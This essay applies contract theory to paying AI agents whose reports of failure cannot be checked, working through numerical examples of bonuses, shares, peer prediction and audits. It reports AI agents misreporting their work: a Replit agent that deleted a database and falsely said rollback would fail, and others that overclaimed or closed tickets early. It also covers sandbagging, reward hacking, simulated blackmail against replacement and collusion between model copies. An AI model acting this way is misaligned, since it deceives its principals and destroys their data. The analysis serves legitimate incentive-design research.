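# Paying AI agents whose reports of failure cannot be verified

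## Who pays whom, and what cannot be checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, send messages and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. People who hand work to such agents depend heavily on the agents' own accounts of how it went, including reports of failure. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how payment shapes the conduct of people who work for others, deals with the problem of how to pay or reward an agent that reports failure when the other side cannot check the report.

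In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds and hosts software, when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told him that a rollback (restoring an earlier saved state) would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known which recovery options existed, but he could not tell which. The agent's claim was not especially hard to test, since Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described rollback as reversing database changes.

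Lemkin was lucky that his own attempt succeeded. If it had failed too, he still would not have known whether the data were gone for good. A report of failure usually has several possible explanations: the task was impossible, the agent had bad luck, it hardly tried, or it succeeded and is withholding the result. Smaller cases of the same kind turn up in user forums. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts about AI agents, including one from a user whose agent claimed it could not email anyone although it had a connection to Gmail. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

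### Terms

The principal sets a task and pays for it, and the agent does the task and reports on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the 1976 definition by the economists Jensen and Meckling, who described the relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to it. When a company buys an AI service, the agent in this economic sense is the firm that sells it, not the software called an "AI agent".

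A report is whatever the agent communicates about what it did and what resulted. An outcome is verifiable if the parties can establish it well enough for payment to depend on it. A customer may know that a piece of work is useless, but that outcome is not verifiable if the customer cannot prove it to the seller, a payment platform or a court.

Moral hazard is the problem that an agent whose effort is hidden may work less hard than agreed. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes it as the agent not working as hard on the principal's project as it would on its own. Economists distinguish this from adverse selection, where the agent's type is hidden. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) separates the two by timing, with hidden information coming before the parties deal with each other and hidden action coming during the work. If an agent accepted a job it could never have done,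 that is adverse selection; if it could have done the job but did not try, that is moral hazard. In both cases the principal may receive the same report, "I was unable to complete the task."

Limited liability is the limit on what a principal can make an agent pay or lose, often because the agent owns nothing. It matters a good deal when an agent fails, because the obvious remedy is a fine, and an agent that owns nothing cannot pay one.

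### Two kinds of false report

An agent makes a false failure report when it understates what it achieved, or says it tried and failed when it never tried. An agent that never tried saves the effort and still collects any pay that does not depend on success. An agent that succeeded can keep the output. For instance, a contractor hired to look for security flaws can find one, report finding none, and sell it elsewhere. Sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately underperforms, is similar, but the system withholds an ability rather than a finished product.

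A false success report, or overclaim, claims more than the agent achieved and gains the agent unearned pay. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim, without guessing at motives, as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context. An example is claiming to have read a file the agent never opened. A response can therefore be an overclaim even if the delivered work is right. Smyth and colleagues found explicit overclaims in about half of the incomplete file reviews they examined. The pay need not be money. One user in the Reddit posts described an agent whose operators measured it on how fast it resolved support tickets, and said it began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed a fix.

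A false report of failure is harder to expose than an overclaim. An overclaim usually leaves something to inspect, such as a file, a closed ticket or a customer who still has the problem. Inspection takes work, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI output shifts the burden of checking onto the user because it can look competent without being accurate. But a false failure report leaves no product to inspect. To refute it, the principal has to show that the task was possible, and often the only way to do that is to do the task, as Lemkin did, which loses the benefit of delegating it. A complete log of the agent's actions can show that the agent ran no commands before giving up, but not whether a better attempt would have worked.

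A principal that pays more for reported success also gives the agent more to gain by overclaiming, while higher pay for reported failure increases the gain from idling or hiding what it produced.

### Three things "payment" can mean

A customer who buys an AI agent's work pays the firm that runs the agent. The firm decides which model to use and how much computation to spend, and the customer sees only the result. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies these hidden choices and argues that billing by computational effort creates a severe moral hazard. If the firm runs a cheap model briefly and passes on a report of failure, it saves the cost of a serious attempt, while the customer goes without the work and perhaps loses the fee. Because the firm has assets, a reputation and a legal address, the customer can punish it by demanding a refund, going elsewhere or suing, but only if they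 can show that something went wrong.

Developers also speak of rewarding a model in training, but the word is misleading there. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is called a reward, but the model does not own it and cannot save or spend it. A grader that gives full marks to a false claim of success makes such claims more common in the finished model. A grader that scores "this cannot be done" as highly as a real solution teaches the model to give up. Both errors hurt the developer, whose product is worse, and then its customers, and nobody profits from them.

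In training, the developer punishes a model by giving it a low score. Limited liability has no obvious counterpart here, because the developer can make that score as low as it likes, whatever the model "owns". The developer is instead limited by detection, since a grader can penalise only the false reports it recognises. A harsh penalty for those may favour false reports that are harder to catch.

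Some researchers propose a third arrangement, in which people offer an AI system resources it may want. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It suggests compensating them for help they would otherwise withhold, such as providing evidence of their own misbehaviour or ending sabotage. In such a deal, the AI system would gain from a false report, and the people who paid for its best efforts would lose. People could also take the help and then refuse to pay, because, as *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* observes, an AI system lacks the legal personhood needed to hold property or enforce a contract. For the same reason, people could not punish the system by seizing its property. Developers could retrain it or withdraw it from use, but *Notes on cooperating with unaligned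 AIs* advises against trying to deter, punish or threaten AI systems into good behaviour, because this is the opposite of a deal that benefits both sides.

### Does the theory fit AI agents?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) make the general case in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the principal-agent framework applies to AI agents. They focus mainly on systems where a supervising model splits a task among subordinate models, so the principal may itself be a machine, but they extend the argument to a human who delegates to a model. The framework requires that the agent knows things the principal cannot easily observe and that their goals can diverge.

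The argument for the first condition is strong, and it does not depend on what, if anything, a model wants. A subordinate model works from its own context window (the limited text a model can take in at once), which its supervisor does not automatically share. Nobody can simply read a model's reasons off its parameters, and its written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. A principal could in theory study every step, but there is no point in delegating a task if checking it takes longer than doing it.

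The second condition is more doubtful. Rauba and colleagues cite simulated tests in which models resorted to deception and blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and their instructions. Those results show that goals can diverge in scenarios built to make them diverge, but not that an agent given an ordinary task, such as fixing a spreadsheet, would prefer to do something else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes nearly the opposite view, that an artificial agent has no interests of its own and so lacks an employee's taste for leisure. On this view, divergence still arises from objectives that nobody can write down completely and from information that the agent uses but the principal never sees. The disagreement affects whether a bonus would help. A bonus might change the behavior of an agent that gives up early because it prefers to save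 effort, but one offered at the time of the task may do nothing if the agent gives up because its instructions or training treated giving up as acceptable.

Rauba and colleagues anticipate the objection that language models are not the payoff-maximisers of economic theory. They reply that developers explicitly train these models to optimise objective functions, so the assumption that agents maximise payoffs is often more apt for models than for people. This reply seems too quick, because training a model with an objective does not guarantee that the model will pursue that objective, let alone a payment that someone mentions to it afterwards. In a well-known example cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent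 learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Whether present models care about pay has to be tested. In one test that Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes, an offer of money changed a model's behaviour no more than a chance to have its objections heard. Rauba and colleagues also concede that a "contract" with a model is ill-defined.

So the theory applies better in some settings than in others. It applies to a firm that sells AI services about as well as to any other firm, since the firm responds to money. In training, it can identify which behaviour scores best under a given grading rule, and therefore which behaviour training will tend to favour, without describing anyone's motives. Applying it to deals with AI systems requires an extra premise. The *Taxonomy of barriers* states a minimal version: the system must behave better when people offer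 the deal than when they do not, and must respond to whether they keep their word.

### A worked example

Different ways of paying the agent can be compared using a small numerical example. Success at a task is worth 100 to the principal, and failure is worth 0. Effort costs the agent 12. The task succeeds 80% of the time with effort and 20% without it. The agent owns nothing, so its pay cannot fall below zero. Both sides care only about average payoffs, and the agent has no better-paid use for its time.

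Effort is worth its cost of 12, because it raises the average value of the task from 20 to 80. A fixed payment will not induce it, because the agent receives the same amount either way and saves 12 by doing nothing. A principal who can offer only fixed payments therefore does best to pay nothing and accept an average value of 20.

Now let the outcome be verifiable, and let the principal pay a bonus *b* for success and nothing for failure. The agent makes the effort if its average gain from working is at least its average gain from idling:

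0.8*b* − 12 ≥ 0.2*b*, which means 0.6*b* ≥ 12, or *b* ≥ 20.

A bonus of 20 is just enough to get the agent to work. At exactly 20 the agent is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it then works. Average pay is 0.8 × 20 = 16, so the principal keeps 80 − 16 = 64. The agent gains 4 after subtracting its cost of effort.

That 4 is due to limited liability. A penniless agent can't pay for failure, so the whole incentive has to come from the reward for success. If the agent had some wealth, the principal could pay it 16 for success and charge it 4 for failure. The gap would still be 20, so the agent would still work, but its average pay would drop to 12 and the principal would keep 68.

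Even in this favourable case, a failure is poor evidence about whether the agent worked. An agent that always works still fails one time in five, and is not paid when it does. If the principal initially thought the agent was equally likely to have worked or idled, a verified failure should lower the probability it assigns to the agent having worked to 20%, which is hard on an agent that worked but was unlucky.

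All of these figures depend on the principal being able to verify the outcome. If it cannot, the bonus has to be based on the agent's report, and an agent that did no work can report success and collect 20. An agent that can keep what it produces will instead hide any success worth more than 20 to it.

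## Theory: fixed pay, output shares and risk when no report can be checked

If the principal pays a bonus of 20 based only on the agent's own report, the agent makes no effort. An idle agent still produces an average value of 20, but the bonus uses up all of it and leaves the principal with 0. The principal would have kept that 20 by offering no pay at all.

### Why pay cannot depend on a free report

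Every other schedule of pay for reports has the same flaw. Suppose the principal announces a payment for each possible report. The agent works or idles, sees the result, and picks a report. All reports are equally easy to send, and the principal cannot check any of them, so the agent sends the one with the highest payment, *M*. It receives *M* whether it succeeded, failed or never started, so the schedule is equivalent to a fixed payment of *M*. Working leaves the agent with *M* − 12 and idling leaves it with *M*, so it idles.

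Paying by the reported percentage of completion does not help. If each claimed percentage point earns 0.2, an agent that finished 40% of the job can claim 100% and collect 20 instead of 8. If the principal pays more for admitting failure than for claiming success, the agent always reports failure. Asking for a longer explanation or a stated level of confidence only gives the agent more reports to choose from, as long as it can write any of them without effort.

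Only a flat pay schedule can make honesty the agent's best choice. *Module 6*, Georgiadis's lecture notes on contracts, gives a short proof for the reverse case, where only the principal sees the output. The same proof works for the agent. Let *w*(*i*) be the pay for reporting outcome *i*. An agent that obtained *i* must not gain by reporting *j*, so *w*(*i*) ≥ *w*(*j*). The same condition for an agent that obtained *j* gives *w*(*j*) ≥ *w*(*i*), so the two payments must be equal.

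The proof assumes that the agent cares only about its pay and loses nothing by lying. It does not cover an agent that dislikes lying or a principal that sometimes audits.

A fixed payment at least gives the agent no reason to exaggerate the result. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, note that when people's pay does not depend on how they rate products, they do as well by rating honestly as by any other policy, but no better. A principal that mainly wants to know what happened, and does not need to use pay to motivate effort, may therefore reasonably pay a flat sum. But an agent that can use a success it hides still gains by reporting failure, and an agent that idled may still claim that it tried if it fears losing the next job.

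### Wage, share and fee

Economists developed much of the theory of alternatives to a fixed wage by studying farms. A landlord can pay a worker a wage, give the worker a share of the crop, or rent the worker the land for a fixed fee and let the worker keep the whole crop. *Incentives and Risk Sharing in Sharecropping* (Stiglitz, 1974) treats all three as cases of one linear contract, in which the worker receives a fraction α of the output plus a fixed sum β. A wage has α = 0, pure sharecropping has β = 0, and a fixed-fee rental has α = 1 and a negative β, because the worker pays the landlord.

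In the running example, a 20% share pays the agent 20 for success and nothing for failure, the same as the earlier bonus. If both sides can see the output, the share gets a risk-neutral agent (one that cares only about averages) to work. The principal keeps 64 on average.

The agent pays a fixed fee up front and keeps whatever it produces. Working brings it 80 − 12 = 68 on average and idling brings it 20, so it works. The fee does not affect this choice, since the agent owes it either way. The agent would pay up to 68 for the right to do the task. The principal does not need to see anything. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent, because a suitable division of the risk already solves the problem.

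Three obstacles limit the use of a fixed fee. First, an agent that owns nothing cannot pay 68 in advance. If the principal lets it pay later out of the proceeds, it can pay only after a success, so it can avoid the fee by falsely reporting failure. Second, the output must be worth something to the agent. A firm might pay for access to a body of records if it can sell what it finds there, but a customer's repaired database is worthless to the vendor that repaired it. Third, the principal may know more about the task than the agent does, and a principal that knows a task is hopeless has an incentive to sell it.

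A share avoids the up-front payment, but economists long regarded it as wasteful. A tenant who keeps half the crop stops working when half of what another hour adds no longer justifies the effort, even if all of it would. Cheung (1969), in *Transaction Costs, Risk Aversion, and the Choice of Contractual Arrangements*, moved the discussion towards how contracts divide risk. He held that a share contract could be efficient where the landlord can monitor the tenant's work. According to Allen and Lueck, his book of the same year worked out the case where contracting costs nothing. That assumption fails when the principal cannot tell whether the agent worked.

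Stiglitz shows that sharecropping causes no shortage of effort if the contract can specify the amount of work and enforcing it is free. If the contract cannot specify the work at all, the share gives the worker a reason to do it. The best share for a risk-averse worker then lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is larger when effort responds more strongly to the share and smaller when the worker is more averse to risk. For a risk-neutral worker the best share is 1, which means the worker keeps all the output and pays the landowner a fixed fee.

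He also explains why a landlord might base pay on the crop rather than on a simpler count of work done. Two labourers may pull the same number of weeds in an hour, one taking the obvious weeds from two acres and the other clearing a single acre completely. Paying by the weed would earn them the same amount, although one was more thorough. Paying an AI agent by the number of files it edits has the same weakness, even if the count is accurate.

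### What the risk costs

A share or a fee makes the agent's income depend partly on luck. To put a price on this, economists often assume constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the agent dislikes a given gamble equally however rich it is. A number *r* measures the strength of the dislike. An uncertain payment *W* is then worth as much to the agent as the sure sum

CE = −(1/*r*) × ln(average of e^(−*rW*)),

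known as the certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the average payment minus this sum.

Take *r* = 0.05 and an agent that works, and leave the cost of effort aside for the moment. Under the 20% share it receives 20 with probability 0.8, and

CE = −20 × ln(0.8e^(−1) + 0.2) ≈ 14.1.

Average pay is 16, so the risk premium is about 1.9. If the agent keeps all the output, it receives 100 with probability 0.8, and

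CE = −20 × ln(0.8e^(−5) + 0.2) ≈ 31.7.

The average is 80, so the premium is about 48. The stake is five times as large and the premium about 25 times as large, because the premium grows roughly with the square of the stake.

Effort costs this agent 12, so the most it would pay for the task is 31.7 − 12 = 19.7, slightly less than the 20 the principal gets from an unpaid agent that does no work. Because the agent is risk-averse, a 20% share is also no longer quite enough to make it work. Working is worth 14.1 − 12 = 2.1 to the agent, while idling, with its one-in-five chance of 20, is worth 2.7. The share has to rise to about 21.2%, which leaves the principal with 63 on average.

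Whether *r* = 0.05 is realistic depends on who the agent is. A person doing a single job may be very averse to risk. A large AI vendor handling thousands of unrelated jobs can average out good and bad luck, so it should behave almost as if it were risk-neutral, unless the jobs all fail together because they depend on the same model.

A standard linear formula gives the size of the best share. *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) extended it to jobs with several tasks. With one task, output is *x* = *e* + noise, where *e* is effort, measured by the output it adds on average, and the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². Pay is *F* + *sx*, where *F* is a fixed sum and *s* is the share. Effort costs the agent *ce*²/2, so *c* measures how quickly the cost of each extra unit of effort rises.

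One more unit of effort earns the agent *s* and costs it *ce*, so it chooses *e* = *s*/*c*. The risk premium is *rs*²σ²/2. Output minus the cost of effort minus the risk premium gives the total gain that the two sides have to divide:

*s*/*c* − *s*²/(2*c*) − *rs*²σ²/2.

This is largest when

*s* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

The fixed sum *F* does not affect the best share, because it only determines how the gain is divided. Suppose *r* = 0.05, *c* = 0.05 and the standard deviation σ is 40, as it is in the running example when the agent works. Then *rc*σ² = 4 and the best share is 20%. (Effort in the running example is all or nothing, so it supplies no value for *c*, and this one is chosen to give a round answer.) If σ falls to 20, the best share rises to 50%. The best share is 100% when *r* = 0. For any positive *r*, it falls towards zero, which is a fixed wage, as σ grows without limit.

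### Which other facts should affect pay

Output depends partly on luck, so a principal might want to base pay on other evidence as well. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, shows that a signal that is free to obtain can make both sides better off if and only if it adds information about effort beyond what output provides, however noisy the signal is.

His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running, though it may break down because of a component he doesn't control. If both sides can tell which component failed, the best contract pays him more after a breakdown outside his control than after one within it. Similarly, an AI vendor and its customer could agree that a failure will cost the vendor less if an independent log shows that an outside service the agent needed was down.

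Holmström assumes that both parties observe a signal produced by effort and chance. Both parties also observe the agent's report, but the agent chooses what it says. Once pay depends on the report, the agent sends the same one whether or not the agent worked. This makes the report useless for setting pay, and the log would be useless too if the agent could write it.

Holmström's test also needs a qualification in a setting close to this one. *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* considers a principal that must pay an agent both to produce a new project and to announce honestly that it is finished. In that setting, whether a signal belongs in the contract depends on both how informative it is and how severe the conflict between the principal and the agent is.

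### When only one side sees the output

The table compares the three payments in the running example. It sets the wage at zero because a higher wage would buy nothing more. The figures for the share apply if both sides see the output, and those for the fee apply if the agent can pay in advance.

| Payment | Who bears the risk | Effort | Which lie pays | Principal's average, risk-neutral agent | Principal's average, agent with *r* = 0.05 |
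|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | Principal | None | Hiding a success the agent can use | 20 | 20 |
| Output share | Both | Full, if the share is at least 20% (21.2% for the risk-averse agent) | Hiding output, if the agent holds it; denying its value, if only the principal sees it | 64 | 63 |
| Fixed fee, agent keeps all output | Agent | Full | None if the agent pays in advance; claiming failure if it pays later | 68 | 19.7 |

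Suppose the agent holds the output and could use or sell it for its full value of 100. If its share is 20%, it must hand over 80 after a success, but it can keep all 100 by reporting failure. With any share below 100%, the agent gains by underreporting, so the principal can reliably collect only a fixed fee.

If the output is worth less to the agent than to the principal, the principal can still get the agent to disclose a success by giving it a large enough share. An agent that could sell a success elsewhere for 60 must be paid at least 60 to hand it over, which leaves the principal with 0.8 × 40 = 32 on average. Holmström notes a similar limit in insurance. When only the insured person can reveal a loss, the insurer cannot enforce a deductible larger than the loss, because the person would not report it.

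Now suppose the principal receives the output and only the principal can tell what it is worth. A customer might receive an analysis, use it profitably and tell the vendor it was useless. If a bad evaluation saves the customer 20, the vendor can expect bad evaluations and has no reason to try. Economists call this the problem of subjective evaluation. The standard treatment is Bentley MacLeod's *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (2003).

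The solution in Georgiadis's notes, which draw on MacLeod, is for the principal to pay the same amount whatever evaluation it reports. The agent receives less after the worst evaluation, so the difference must go to a third party. In the running example, the principal always pays 20, which goes to the agent after a success and to the third party after a failure. The principal then gains nothing by calling a success a failure, and a risk-neutral agent works because it faces the same incentive as under the verifiable bonus. The principal keeps 80 − 20 = 60 instead of 64, but it can recover the missing 4 by selling the third party's claim in advance for its average value.

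Such arrangements are vulnerable to renegotiation. In *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, Lang (2023) notes that after a bad evaluation the principal and the agent would both rather split the money than give it to an outsider. If the principal expects to renegotiate, it again has a reason to give bad evaluations. Lang replaces the third party with a lottery. A sure payment of 26 and a one-in-five chance of 130 cost a risk-neutral principal the same on average, but the lottery is worth only about 4.5 to an agent with *r* = 0.05. If the principal pays the sure sum after a good evaluation and the lottery after a bad one, it gains nothing by lying, and the agent finds it just worthwhile to work.

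In *A Note on the Optimality of Bonus Pay* (MacLeod, 1999), the agent's opinion also affects what the principal pays. The principal pays a bonus if it considers the work acceptable, and pays a penalty if it evaluates the work negatively and the agent disagrees. The arrangement works better the more closely their opinions agree.

Neither third-party payments nor lotteries make it workable to base pay on the agent's own report. Sending money to a third party works when the principal makes the report and the agent does the work, because the principal's payment can stay constant while the agent's varies. When the agent reports on its own work, its pay would have to stay constant to keep it honest and vary to make it work. Lotteries fail too, because the agent can pick whichever lottery it prefers whether it succeeded or failed.

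### Comparing several agents' reports

If the principal can give the same task to more than one agent, it can pay each agent based on what the others report. Miller and colleagues devised this method, called peer prediction, for product reviews, where there may be no objective result to check a reviewer against. The numbers in their example also work for failure reports. Suppose a task is equally likely to be hard or easy, and an honest attempt fails 85% of the time if the task is hard and 45% if it is easy. Overall, 65% of honest attempts fail.

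Paying two agents when their reports agree does not ensure honest reports. An agent that has succeeded should conclude that the task is probably easy, but it should still expect a 54% chance that the other agent failed, so it reports failure to match the other report.

Miller and colleagues instead treat each agent's report as a forecast of the other's. A report of failure implies a 71% chance that the other agent failed, and a report of success implies a 54% chance that it failed. The principal scores each agent by how well its implied forecast fits the other agent's report, using a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. One such rule uses the logarithm of the forecast probability. Under this rule, an agent that succeeded expects a score of −0.69 if it reports success and −0.75 if it reports failure. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by lying as long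 as the others are honest.

Because the difference is only 0.06, the principal must scale up the payments to make effort worthwhile. With these probabilities, an effort cost of 12 and no negative payments, the cheapest scheme pays each agent 105 when both report failure, 195 when both report success, and nothing when they disagree. Average pay is about 80 per agent, compared with 16 for the same effort in the running example, where the outcome was verifiable. So peer prediction can be expensive when one agent's result reveals little about another's. This matters less in training, where the payments are scores that cost the developer nothing.

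Collusion is a bigger problem. Two agents that always report success collect 195 each without working, and two that always report failure collect 105 each. Two honest, hard-working agents average about 68 after the cost of effort. Both kinds of collusion are also equilibria, since an agent that deviates alone gets nothing.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks respondents both to answer and to predict how common each answer will be. Answers that are more common than the group predicted receive high scores, so a respondent in the minority has no reason to join the majority. The principal does not need to know the probabilities in advance, but the method still relies on what the group believes.

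*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, and reports that it is effective and resists deception. However, Miller and colleagues assume that raters' errors are independent of each other, given the difficulty of the task. That assumption is likely to fail if the second opinion on an AI agent's work comes from another copy of the same model, which is the natural way to get one.

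If two copies of a model share a blind spot, both can try hard, fail and truthfully report failure. The scheme above would give them every reason to be honest, but the second report would add almost nothing to the first. The principal would learn that this model cannot do the task, when it wanted to know whether the task can be done.

Copies can also collude without communicating. Suppose each copy glances at the task, forms the same first impression of whether it is feasible, and reports that impression as the result of an attempt. Their reports always agree, so each copy collects at least 105 without attempting the task. Agents from different developers are safer only to the extent that their errors and first impressions differ.

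## Theory: audits, penalties and payment for admitting failure

Comparing reports is of little use to a principal if its only other report comes from a copy of the same model. The principal can instead pay for audits, which establish what the agent achieved. If audits were free, it would audit every report and pay the bonus of 20 from the benchmark contract. Because audits cost money, it has to decide which reports to audit and how often, which depends on which lie the agent would profit from.

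### Audits of reported failure

Some agents hold their own output and gain by understating it. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, assumed that only the agent sees the output unless someone pays to verify it, after which both sides know it exactly. The two sides agree on a payment for each level of output, and on which reports will lead to an audit, before either knows what the output will be. Economists call this model costly state verification.

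Because the agent can lie, these agreements must meet two conditions. All reports that are not audited must carry the same payment. An agent whose report leads to an audit must pay less than that amount, even including the cost of the audit, which the agent bears in Townsend's model. Otherwise it would rather pay the fixed amount and avoid the audit. Under these conditions, Townsend found that the best contract limits audits to reports of low output. He compared it to a bond, on which a firm pays a fixed sum unless it declares bankruptcy, and to insurance with a deductible, where people claim only for large losses.

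Gale and Hellwig (1985) showed that in a simple model of borrowing and lending the best contract is standard debt. The agent owes a fixed repayment. If it says it cannot pay, the principal audits it and takes whatever it has.

Suppose a principal gives a firm access to a set of records, and the firm pays for access out of what it earns from them. Those earnings are equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. If the firm owes a fixed 30, it can pay in full 70% of the time. The rest of the time, the principal takes all the earnings, which average 15 in those cases. The principal receives 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 15 = 25.5 on average, and it audits only the 30% of reports that claim earnings below 30.

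A 51% share of earnings brings in the same average payment, 0.51 × 50 = 25.5. But the payment rises with earnings at every level, so the firm would gain by sending any low report that the principal does not check. The principal therefore has to audit every report except one of exactly 100. If an audit costs 10, the principal keeps an average of 22.5 under the fixed repayment and about 15.5 under the share. Townsend offered this as a simple explanation of why closely held firms issue bonds to outsiders.

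The principal takes all the earnings after an audit because taking less would require more audits. If it took only half of low earnings, it would have to raise the fixed repayment to about 34 to collect the same amount on average, and would then have to audit 34% of reports.

Debt puts most of the risk on the agent. Under the fixed repayment, the standard deviation of income is 23 for the firm and 8 for the principal, while under the share it is 14 for the firm and 15 for the principal. Townsend's own contract exposes a risk-averse agent to less risk. If the principal is risk-neutral and each audit costs a fixed sum, the best contract leaves the agent with the same amount after every audit, however bad the outcome. The principal may have to pay the agent to bring it up to that amount, which is in effect payment for proven failure.

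Output in this model depends on luck alone. An audit shows what the agent has, not whether it tried, so a firm that never opened the records and earned nothing would pass. Debt discourages such idling by letting the firm keep everything it earns above 30, but this gives no incentive to an agent that has no use for the output.

Lacker's *Why Is There Debt?* describes a substitute for audits. An agent that pays less than it owes hands over other property that it values as much as the shortfall. A firm that owes 30 and reports earnings of 10 pays the 10 and gives up property it values at 20, so it gains nothing by understating its earnings. The property has to be worth more to the agent than to the principal, or they would do better to use it as ordinary payment. An honest but unlucky agent loses property too. In the example, the firm gives up property that it values at 4.5 on average. Even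 if the property is worthless to the principal, this loss is smaller than the cost of auditing 30% of reports when an audit costs more than 15.

### Random audits and refunds

The principal need not audit every suspicious report. Suppose an agent holds 100, owes 50, and loses everything if an audit exposes a lie. If it pays, it keeps 50. If it claims to have nothing and faces an audit with probability *p*, it keeps 100 × (1 − *p*) on average. A risk-neutral agent pays if

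50 ≥ 100 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 50%.

Checking half of the failure reports is therefore as effective as checking them all. Townsend had already recognised that random audits could improve on his contract. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) found that in very general circumstances the principal should audit some reports at random and reward people the audit shows to be honest.

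Random audits help the share much more than they help debt. A firm that earned exactly 30 and owes 30 keeps nothing if it pays, so it has nothing to lose by lying, and only a certain audit deters it. Under the 51% share every firm keeps 49% of its earnings, which an audit can put at risk. After a report of *y*, the audit chance that keeps every richer firm honest is

*p*(*y*) = 0.51 × (100 − *y*)/(100 − 0.51*y*).

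That is 51% after a report of 0, 34% after a report of 50, and 0% after a report of 100. The average is about 31%, almost as low as under debt.

Rewarding honesty reduces the number of audits further. In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) studied a risk-neutral principal that collects money from a risk-neutral agent of unknown wealth. They found that the efficient probability of an audit falls as the reported amount rises, and that the principal should charge more upfront and give a refund if an audit confirms the report. For example, a firm that reports earnings of 40 pays 29.4 instead of 20.4 and gets it all back if an audit confirms the report, which has a probability of about 31%. An honest firm still pays 20.4 on average. A firm that earned more and claims 40 also pays 29.4 but can never collect the refund, so lying is less attractive and the principal needs fewer audits.

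| Contract (each brings the principal 25.5 on average) | Reports audited | Standard deviation of agent's income | Standard deviation of principal's receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed repayment of 30, certain audits | 30% | 23 | 8 |
| 51% share, certain audits | Nearly 100% | 14 | 15 |
| 51% share, random audits | 31% | 14 | 15 |
| 51% share, random audits with refunds | 26% | 18 | 19 |

The case for debt therefore depends on the assumption that audits are all-or-nothing. Lacker calls this assumption an ad hoc restriction and adds that many real financial arrangements use random audits.

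Border and Sobel do not let the principal take more than the agent has. Without such a limit, the principal could audit almost nobody and threaten enormous fines. Rare but huge refunds would have the same effect, so they also had to limit rewards. Otherwise, the principal could always save a little more by making the refund larger and the audit rarer.

The agent may also be able to prove its own case. In *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof*, Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) model a principal and an agent who can both spend money on evidence. An agent that has hidden something never looks for proof, because the proof would expose it, so a refund for proven honesty goes only to honest agents. The principal searches less as the agent reveals more, and in their model auditing with certainty is never optimal. An AI vendor that reports failure could similarly earn back part of its fee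 by commissioning an account of what went wrong, but this helps only if someone independent of the vendor writes it.

### Audits of reported success

If an agent overclaims, the principal has to audit its claims of success. In the running example, effort costs the agent 12 and raises the chance of success from 20% to 80%. The principal pays a bonus *b* for a claim of success and failure pay *f* for an admission of failure, and audits each success claim with probability *p*. If the audit finds the claim false, the agent loses the bonus and pays a penalty *P*.

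An agent that has failed tells the truth if

*f* ≥ (1 − *p*)*b* − *pP*.

An honest agent makes the effort if 0.8*b* + 0.2*f* − 12 ≥ 0.2*b* + 0.8*f*, which means

*b* − *f* ≥ 20.

Without audits, honesty requires *f* to be at least *b*, which contradicts the effort condition. With *p* = 0.5 and no penalty, the cheapest solution is *b* = 40 and *f* = 20. Average pay is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36, compared with 16 when the outcome is verifiable.

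The principal would save nothing by dropping the payment of 20 for admitting failure and keeping everything else the same. An agent that failed would claim success and collect 40 half the time, or 20 on average, which is what it would have got for admitting failure. The agent would still make the effort, since success would still be worth 20 more to it than failure, and average pay would still be 36. But 20% of the jobs would now end in a false report.

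Failure pay has to be high enough for honesty and low enough for effort. With a bonus of 40, both limits are at 20. With a bonus of 30, honesty requires at least 15 and effort allows at most 10, so no failure pay works. A principal that introduces failure pay without raising the bonus may therefore get truthful reports of failure from agents that have stopped trying. (The same two inequalities apply when *b* and *f* are scores in training.)

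Combining the inequalities gives the lowest failure pay that works:

*f* = 20(1 − *p*)/*p* − *P*, or zero if this is negative.

Rarer audits become expensive quickly, as the table shows for *P* = 0.

| Chance of auditing a success claim | Failure pay | Bonus | Average pay | Principal keeps, before audit costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 16 | 64 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 21 | 59 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 36 | 44 |
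| 25% | 60 | 80 | 76 | 4 |

The principal can always pay nothing and keep the 20 that an idle agent produces, so an audit chance *p* below about 31% is not worthwhile. If an audit costs *k*, pay and audits together cost 20/*p* − 4 + 0.8*pk*, which is lowest at *p* = 5/√*k*. The principal should audit every success claim if an audit costs 25 or less, audit success claims at random if it costs between 25 and 64, and pay nothing if it costs more than 64.

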